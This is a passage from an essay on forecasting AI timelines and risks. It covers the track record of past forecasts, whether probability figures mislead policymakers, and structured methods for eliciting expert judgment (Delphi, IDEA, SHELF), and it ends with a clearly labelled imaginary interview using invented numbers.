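There is better evidence that a badly prepared question can distort forecasts. The AI Digest survey gave a revenue figure that was months old. LEAP made a similar mistake when it asked what share of Americans' working time would involve help from generative AI. It showed panelists a starting level of 2%, from an early version of a paper, but a later version put the figure at around 4.1%. Most forecasters then expected about 4% by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the result was 5.7%. If they were doubling whatever number they saw, the correct one would have led them to about 8%, which is too high. So the old figure probably affected the answers, but it isn't clear that it made them less accurate.

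### From next year's scores to 2050

The LEAP experts who predicted 3.4 hours also gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, the system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a worker at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

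The panel's forecasts of test scores were too low, but that doesn't necessarily mean 2050 is too late. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions a similar inference from accurate forecasts. The 2025 forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" suggest that such AI is on track for 2030. But in the same survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it sooner. Their scores were slightly better, though the difference could be chance.

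Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but differ by decades on when AGI will arrive. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A large part of their disagreement is about whether benchmarks are a good guide to progress towards human-level AI, which accurate benchmark forecasts will not settle.

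The 2022 tournament had a similar result for risk. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute had hoped to use this accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust.

Test scores may also overstate practical ability. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and AI agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures for AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An AI that can handle a day-long test task may therefore be reliable only on much shorter ordinary tasks.

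The time horizon is an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The panel's forecast was still wrong, since panelists were predicting the figure that METR would publish, but these problems make it harder to say what horizon would amount to AGI.

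Forecasters have a mixed record on non-technical questions. They underestimated revenue, which suggests that customers found AI more useful than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it had passed $100 billion by July. But respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern, and most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) argues that people who earned a reputation by extending technical trends have a worse record on politics and culture, and that these will increasingly determine how AI goes. The State of AI Report's grades fit the claim about track records, with 63% for predictions about research and 38% for geopolitics.

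The record supports moving the panel's date somewhat earlier, but it doesn't show how far. Experts who didn't foresee a proof one year away probably had too slow a picture of AI progress in general, and they gave the 2050 date in spring 2026, months before that proof. Their views hadn't changed much by then. In 2025 and again in that spring survey, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 on average. An adjustment based on the misses would have to assume that AI will progress as quickly in jobs that have no benchmark as it did in mathematics and programming.

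The next large batch of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

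## Whether published numbers mislead the people who use them

An honest forecast can still mislead its readers. A minister who hears "5%" may not know whether an expert calculated it or guessed, and may treat it the same either way. This problem is separate from any harm that giving a number does to the expert's own thinking. To judge it, we need to know what readers do with a number and what they would have done with words.

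### Extinction probabilities as a basis for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They reason that a government owes an explanation to the people who lose out from its policies, such as a ban on companies releasing open AI models. A forecaster's estimate of 10% is an adequate explanation only if the forecaster can justify that number.

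People usually justify a probability by counting similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

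A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the rare large ones. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some forecasts, such as Bio Anchors, start from the brain's computing power, but their assumptions have much less support and they don't address loss of control.

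That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, and the reasons they wrote down were mostly speculation.

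Readers might still trust a forecaster who has been right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that scores can't reveal who exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability *p*, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. When *p* is below 1%, G's expected Brier score is worse by

(0.01 − *p*)²

which is at most 0.0001. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this happens on only one question in 100, so G's average score is worse by about 0.0000003. They calculate that it would take roughly a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing F outscore G.

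That figure is so large because they have F and G forecast different events, which lets luck obscure the difference between their scores. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical whenever *p* was above 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 80,000 questions would then be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true chance below 1%. So we could catch someone who exaggerates small risks of a common kind. But nobody has 800 settled questions that resemble AI extinction, so the argument still holds for the case they care about.

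Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. And they doubt that policymakers know how to use the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for estimates about a thousand times lower.

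People who use the numbers in a calculation may be misled even more. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. The first could seem to justify drastic measures that the second would not, even though both percentages may be guesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident of that. The objection seems right, because a government that ignores the estimates still has to choose a policy, and carrying on as before makes sense only if the risk is fairly small.

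Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, also replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that probabilities are useful even for unique events because, for instance, they let people track who has been accurate about AI progress. This argument supports timelines better than extinction estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept it for timelines, and think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful because forecasters can build up a record on them.

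Narayanan and Kapoor worry that readers of milestone forecasts won't know what is being forecast. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Anyone who read only the title and the percentage would have thought the forecast claimed much more.

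### "A fair chance"

Intelligence agencies argued about false precision long before anyone asked for AI timelines. Lowenthal's textbook warns that numbers suggest "a degree of precision that does not exist". A 2007 US intelligence estimate said it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages to express likelihood.

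People who favour numbers usually reply with the example of the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs privately put the odds of success at 30%, but their report to President Kennedy said "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the assessment, said they had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good". According to a 1979 book by Wyden, which Friedman and colleagues cite, Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

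The conclusions of the original document, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, contain no percentage. The Joint Chiefs gave a "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success, but said that ultimate success would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They warned that their information about the invasion force was second and third hand. They were also judging a landing near the city of Trinidad, as the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* notes, and the invasion later took place elsewhere.

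Kennedy may have got some of his optimism from the rest of the assessment. He would have learned more from "30%" than from "a fair chance", but he also needed to know that the odds depended on an uprising.

Readers also misunderstand more ordinary phrases. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's 2017 study used a scale that assigned each phrase a range of probabilities. The table compares each range's midpoint, rounded to the nearest five percentage points, with the average meaning Mosteller and Youtz found in their review of earlier studies.

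| Phrase | Intended meaning | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| Likely | 65% | 69% |
| Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

An analyst who follows the scale and writes "unlikely" for a 35% chance will lead many readers to think the risk is half that size. Readers also took "almost certain" to mean 86% on average, one point above "very likely", although the scale treats them as different categories. Individual readers can be further off than these averages.

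### Testing the illusion of rigor

In the same 2017 study, Friedman and colleagues tested whether numbers make decision-makers overconfident in the advice they receive. They recruited national security professionals, most of them US military officers around the rank of colonel, and 1,458 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants read about fictional decisions, such as whether to send special forces to rescue hostages in Syria. A random half saw the analysts' estimates in words, and the rest saw percentages. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information.

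Seeing numbers did not make people readier to act, or even more responsive to good and bad odds, and it did not make them see less need for further information. We would expect those changes if numbers created an illusion of rigor. On Mechanical Turk, support for acting was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words.

The professionals' results were less consistent. In a group of 208 who read three stories, overall support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, but it fell by 0.92 points in the hostage story with moderate odds. In a second group of 199 who read only that version, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52. Numbers also made the second group more in favor of waiting for more information, a rating that rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

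Friedman and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the charge that numbers create an illusion of rigor. They don't know why numbers made people more cautious, but the table above suggests one reason, which is that the words may have made the rescue sound safer than the percentages did. In the hostage story, analysts thought it "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in the building and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could rescue them if so. Multiplying these percentages gives a 52% chance of success, while multiplying the average readings of the words gives 59%. Analysts called harm to civilians "unlikely", by which they meant a 35% chance, but readers on average take the word to mean 16%.

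The plan may therefore have looked better to people who read the words, much as the invasion did to Kennedy. If so, the numbers made people cautious because they made the analysts' meaning clear. But participants who got words saw all seven phrases in order, which may have helped them.

The experiment doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. Both versions told participants that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information, a warning that headline percentages usually lack. The probabilities in the hostage story were also large, and people may handle 35% much better than 0.01%. The results do suggest that a number with a plain warning needn't lead officials to act rashly.

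When participants made their own estimates, using numbers increased their overconfidence. Stating forecasts as numbers could therefore worsen experts' judgment while making readers decide more carefully, so the effects on the two groups need to be assessed separately.

### Experts who prefer to be vague

Leaving out numbers can also help an expert who wants to mislead. In an experiment reported in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), 500 people each told someone else the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. Half of them could choose between a percentage and a phrase such as "it is probable". These people chose words 14% of the time when they were paid for the other person's accuracy, and 25 percentage points more often when they were paid for pushing the other person's guess up or down.

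People whose partners were paid to push their guesses up guessed 22.7 points higher than people whose partners were paid to push them down. Telling people about their partners' incentives didn't make them discount the messages enough. A second experiment, in which academics described research results to government policymakers, produced a similar pattern.

Many people who talk about AI timelines want their listeners to invest, regulate or relax. A phrase like "quite soon" lets them exaggerate without saying anything clearly false. People can exaggerate with numbers too. In the ball experiment, a minority slanted their percentages enough to move the average by about 10 points, but about three quarters of the time the percentage was no more than 3 points off in the direction that paid.

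### A median without its range

Readers of AI timelines often get one year and no indication of how uncertain it is. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, and that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed.

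Nine months later, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed the date. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all compared the old most likely year with a newer figure based on medians. Some coverage also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.

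Comparing Kokotajlo's old most likely year with his new median makes his forecast seem to have moved by almost four years, which is more than it did. His most likely year moved by about one year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median moved by two or three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame for the mix-up, since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

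Researchers in other fields leave out uncertainty too. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) describes how economists commonly publish point predictions with far more certainty than they can justify, and often say that their incentives tempt them to do this.

For superintelligence, a single year leaves out even more of a forecaster's uncertainty. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range was 2027 to 2195, which left a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2195 or never. Eli Lifland's range was 2028 to 2165.

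Ord argues in a 2026 essay that everyone should hold and state broad timelines. Well-informed people disagree about the date, so anyone with a narrow range must think that nearly all the others are wrong. Many of those people also have very wide ranges. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away.

Ord thinks listeners hear "four years" as "three to five years" and feel entitled to complain once a named year arrives. If that year is 2027 and it passes quietly, they may dismiss the whole subject. Ord prefers to divide the future into periods that matter to the listener, such as US presidential terms. Divided this way, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely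 term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

### Ranges, reasons and revisions

A range shows that the forecaster is unsure of the year, but without at least a median it can make the forecaster seem less sure than they are. Kokotajlo's 80% range for that same level of AI runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A reader who assumed the probability was spread evenly over those years would put the chance of arrival by the end of the next presidential term at about 30%, while Kokotajlo puts it at 63%.

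One of Ord's readers suggested giving the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile, as American universities do for admission test scores. Another said this would only confuse most of their own friends. For general audiences, Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That's better than giving a single year, but "can't rule out" has the same weakness as "a fair chance", since it could mean 1% or 30%.

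Experts can also use ranges to persuade. In Thaler and colleagues' experiment, the other half of the people sending messages chose between an exact percentage and a range ten points wide. Those paid to push their partner's guess were 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. If the true chance was 57%, they could say "between 55 and 65 percent" without lying. Forecasters have less freedom to do this if they always report the same percentiles.

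Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing. The AI Futures Project's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows why such explanations matter. It states that the project's forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The project admitted that this had been unclear, because its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some authors assumed they did not.

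An official deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know whether a forecast already assumes intervention. A forecast of "2030 if nobody intervenes" may be a reason to intervene, but one that counts on intervention can make it look unnecessary. Readers can't tell from a range, however wide, which assumption the forecaster made. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point about asteroids. If the chance of a catastrophic impact is close to zero only because we would divert the asteroid, the low chance isn't a reason to stop preparing to divert one.

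A history of revisions helps readers judge how large the latest change is. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's median as 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The delay that newspapers reported was therefore small compared with the earlier shift, and by mid-2026 the project's timelines had shortened slightly again. Lifland's entries include some reasons for the changes. In July 2022, for example, Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU tests.

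But the figures in the list are not all comparable. The 2070 figure is a later guess at what Kokotajlo's median would have been, based on a 30% chance by 2040. The 2030 figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Some of the 20-year drop during 2020 may therefore come from a change in what Kokotajlo was forecasting.

With these additions, most of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism no longer applies to published timelines, because readers can see what the forecast assumes and check parts of it within a few years. The criticism still applies to extinction estimates. A range from 0.25% to 12% shows how much the experts disagree, but it gives no evidence for any number within it. The range can still help a government choose policies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, and officials can't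 check whether a policy does so unless someone has published the range.

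## Ways of asking that limit the harm

Forecasters are more likely to give ranges, reasons and revisions if asked for them, but most AI surveys ask only once, for a few numbers. Specialists in expert judgment have developed slower procedures meant to keep the questions from distorting the answers, and have tested some of them.

### Whole first or parts first

In Kelly and Simmons's sports experiments, fans picked winners less accurately after predicting details, which suggests asking for the overall estimate first. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Dan Lovallo recommend the opposite order, with the overall judgment last, in their mediating assessments protocol.

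Suppose a company's board is considering whether to buy a competitor. The team investigating the deal first lists a few factors that matter, such as cost savings and the quality of the management. It then rates each factor using only the facts about that factor. The board reviews the ratings one at a time, and nobody may comment on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are on display. The members then vote using their own judgment, without a formula.

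The protocol includes a wait because people form an impression quickly, on little evidence, and then interpret later facts to fit it. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said one of its purposes is "basically to delay intuition".

The best evidence for this order comes from the Israeli army. In 1956 Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than the overall ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. There is no comparable evidence for the business version. A venture capital firm that adopted it was pleased, but Kahneman, Sibony and Lovallo say measuring its effects will take years.

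The two orders suit different situations. Sports fans already had a fairly good overall judgment, and predicting details distracted them from it. The army's interviewers had poor overall judgment, and scoring the traits gave them a better basis for it. Kahneman's method also assumes that people haven't made up their minds yet. Many AI researchers have been discussing timelines for years, so an interviewer can't delay their first impression. No one knows whether that impression is good, like the fans', or poor, like the army interviewers'.

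A sensible compromise is to ask experts for an overall estimate, have them work through the parts of the question, and then ask for a new overall estimate. The first estimate may anchor the answers that follow. Researchers could measure this effect by having a random half of respondents skip the first estimate.

Keeping the result of a calculation separate from the forecaster's own view also helps. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes an Epoch AI model whose default settings gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI. According to the post, these settings don't represent the all-things-considered views of Epoch's staff.

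### Private estimates, shared reasons, private revision

In a Delphi study, experts answer alone, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated AI risks in three monthly rounds. Between rounds, they saw charts of the ratings and the reasons behind them, all without names, so a junior researcher could disagree with a famous one without knowing it.

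The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi with more discussion. The letters stand for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group everyone's anonymous answers and asks people to explain the differences.
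3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a final answer, which may be the same as before.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the final answers mathematically.

The experts choose their own confidence levels, so their ranges aren't directly comparable. The analyst stretches or shrinks each range to a common level, often 80%. If *b* is the best guess, *l* the lowest plausible value and *m* the stated confidence in percent, the new lower end is

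*b* − (*b* − *l*) × 80/*m*

and the upper end works the same way. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 years and they are 60% confident in a range of 4 to 30 years. The adjusted range is 2 to about 37 years. The expert sees this before the final estimate and can change it if it looks wrong.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many starfish of a destructive species divers would count. Seventy-six people answered the first round, and 58 of them completed the second. The researchers could score 13 questions within months.

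After the discussion, 44 people changed at least one best guess, and 36 of them became more accurate. But the typical participant revised only three best guesses, and about a third of a typical person's revisions made the guess less accurate. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it, without becoming wider on average.

Some of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. One participant had predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey, realised the error during the discussion, and changed the answer to 0.6, much closer to the actual result of 0.14. Discussion might also help in AI surveys, where respondents may interpret "every task" very differently. However, Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so people may have improved partly because they thought about the questions twice.

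*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) also found that the method performed well on geopolitical events. Neither study involved forecasts decades ahead.

The procedure takes a lot of work, especially for a question divided into parts, and tired experts may start giving careless answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to provide 50 estimates each for a single model of ransomware attacks. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so each expert had to give 200 numbers, plus written reasons, in the first round alone. IDEA's developers suggest about 20 questions a day.

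### Ranges before best guesses

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan describes another procedure, SHELF, which focuses on the order in which experts give their numbers. In 2014 he used it with five experts to estimate how many long-term health conditions people aged 85 and over would have in 2035, a 21-year horizon similar to that of an AI timeline forecast.

The experts first review a shared file of evidence, so they don't rely only on what they happen to remember. Each then privately writes down a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that a value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator asks them to imagine someone reporting a value just outside the range. If they would believe the report, the range is too narrow.

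The experts give a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, only after they have set their lower and upper limits. They then split each half into two equally likely parts to get the quartiles. Because the interviewer hasn't suggested any numbers, the only anchors are the experts' own limits, and the effects of the two limits should roughly cancel out.

O'Hagan prefers quartiles to 95% ranges because people don't seem to distinguish 95% from "almost sure". He asked people on a training course to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow Airport, a trip that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were almost sure of beating. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but AI surveys that ask for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of being reached may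 have the same problem.

After giving private answers, the SHELF group discusses its differences and agrees on a single distribution, meant to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This is risky for AI timelines because agreement can hide that experts differ by decades and can make the group overconfident. IDEA avoids this by keeping the final answers private and separate.

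The evidence for SHELF is thin. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) found no large experiment comparing it with the other main procedures. It mentions one test with three experts, where the group's answer was better than the three initial ones. It also calls the idea that thinking about limits improves a best guess "sensible but insufficiently tested", at least for the probability of a one-off event.

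An interviewer using SHELF for AI timelines would also need to ask how likely it is that the event never happens, because an upper limit on the date excludes that possibility.

### The same question in two formats

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, nobody answered in both the fixed-years and the fixed-probabilities format, so respondents could not notice whether their answers would conflict. Yet according to Sarma and colleagues, wording can shift an estimate for the same definition of AGI by 10 to 15 years.

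An interviewer can instead ask the same expert questions in both formats, plot the answers on one graph, and ask which ones the expert wants to change. Averaging the two sets of answers automatically would be a mistake, because the expert may have misread one of the questions. The interviewer should ask about other things between the two formats and choose years the expert hasn't already named, or the expert may just repeat the earlier answer.

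Some evidence favors the wider of two conflicting answers. Winman, Hansson and Juslin found in 2004 that people are less overconfident when they judge how likely a given range is than when they produce a range themselves. But the study doesn't show whether reconciling answers from two formats improves forecasts.

### Milestones and conditional questions

When a survey asks about nearer events, experts can check those forecasts within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked about time horizons and AGI in the same survey. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project plans to revise its timelines regularly, and its original model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers.

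These checks are more useful when forecasters write down their reasons. Forecasters underestimated AI's 2025 score on the hacking test Cybench, and a few dozen of them had explained their numbers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that some hadn't extended existing trends, while others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores. The error gave only the first group a reason to change its view of how fast AI was improving.

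A milestone is of little use in a long-range forecast unless the expert says beforehand what it would mean. Experts can do this by answering conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens and how likely it is if the other doesn't.

In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters conditional questions. The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

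| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The two groups therefore nearly agreed about what would follow if AI could do month-long research projects. The experts' number barely moved, which means that they either expected this milestone anyway or didn't think it mattered much. The superforecasters' number more than doubled. For a single forecaster with those probabilities, the chance of reaching the milestone could be at most 8/18, or about 44%, because

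P(acceleration) ≥ P(acceleration if milestone) × P(milestone)

That is only a rough guide here, since the medians may come from different people. The agreement also helps only if AI reaches the milestone, and otherwise the groups could remain far apart.

Both groups thought AI beating humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would tell them little, because many already expected it by 2027. A milestone is most useful when the forecaster is unsure whether it will happen and would change their mind if it did.

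The groups disagreed much more about extreme effects on society, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for all four events, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The written reasons suggest that they disagreed because experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme effects. METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were few participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

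Other researchers have used conditional questions to connect AI test scores with real harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully, given the hardest Cybench task its AI could solve. They then answered the same question for harder tasks.

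Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts under different policies, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether acting would change it. But an expert may expect less harm under strict regulation partly because they imagine a more cautious world in general, so the difference between the forecasts isn't necessarily the effect of the regulation.

### An interview with invented numbers

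The following interview is imaginary, and all its numbers are invented. In December 2026, an interviewer asks a researcher when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Step | Researcher's answer | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Years for given probabilities | 25% by 2032, 50% by 2036, 75% by 2045 | about 61% |
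| Probabilities for given years | 5% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 65% by 2060 | 40% |
| Estimate from parts | 75% × 60% × 80% | 36% |
| Parts after objections | 75% × 70% × 80% × 90% | 38% |
| Conditional on a 2028 milestone | 60% × 50% + 40% × 25% | 40% |
| Final overall estimate | 5% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 70% by 2060 | 40% |

(The 61% assumes a straight line between the researcher's answers for 2036 and 2045.)

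The interviewer writes down the researcher's opening estimate before asking for any reasons, and later asks again in the second format. The two answers conflict, because HLMI can't have a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 but only a 40% chance by 2040. The researcher looks at both on a graph and explains that they thought of programming and research when naming years, but also thought of nurses and plumbers when asked about 2040. The definition of HLMI includes all of these jobs, so the opening estimate was for something narrower.

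The interviewer then asks about three parts, all for 2040. The researcher gives a 75% chance that machines will be better than people at every mental task, a 60% chance that, if so, they will also be better at every physical task, and an 80% chance that, if both are true, they will also be cheaper. HLMI requires all three and nothing else, so multiplying the probabilities doesn't leave out another route to it. The answers show that the researcher is most doubtful about physical work.

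Next the interviewer asks why the estimate might be wrong. The researcher says that AI able to do all mental work would probably speed up robotics, and raises the 60% figure to 70%. The researcher had also assumed that nothing would interrupt AI development. Allowing a 10% chance of an interruption long enough to rule out 2040 brings the total to 38%.

For the milestone, the researcher gives a 60% chance that AI will beat human researchers at month-long projects by the end of 2028. The researcher puts the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 50% if that happens and 25% if it doesn't. The weighted average is 40%, which is consistent with the researcher's other answers. These answers also commit the researcher to raising the 2040 forecast to 50% or lowering it to 25% in two years, depending on whether AI reaches the milestone.

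The agreement between the later steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher had already said 40% and may have chosen parts that would give about the same result. The interviewer can reduce this problem by waiting to multiply until all the parts are written down, but a researcher who is good at arithmetic will probably anticipate the result.

Finally, the researcher puts the calculations aside and gives a new overall estimate. Its median is about 2047, which is 11 years later than the opening estimate. Most of the change came from reading the definition properly, but without the opening estimate and the explanation, a reader might think the researcher had seen evidence of slower progress.

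Keeping the opening estimate also lets researchers check whether the procedure helped. If HLMI arrives by 2040, the opening 61% gets a Brier score of 0.15 and the final 40% gets 0.36. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.37 and 0.16. One interview can't show whether the procedure helps in general, but researchers could run the same steps with many people on questions that resolve within a year and compare their opening and final scores. This would test whether explaining and dividing a forecast does harm. It wouldn't fully test Yudkowsky's worry, because the opening estimate is already a number.

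The interviewer could also ask for the overall estimate again a month later, without asking for reasons. In the poster experiment, people's original preferences came back after the reasons had faded. If the researcher's median moves back towards 2036, the interviewer can ask whether they are again thinking only about programming or no longer believe the arguments that changed their estimate.
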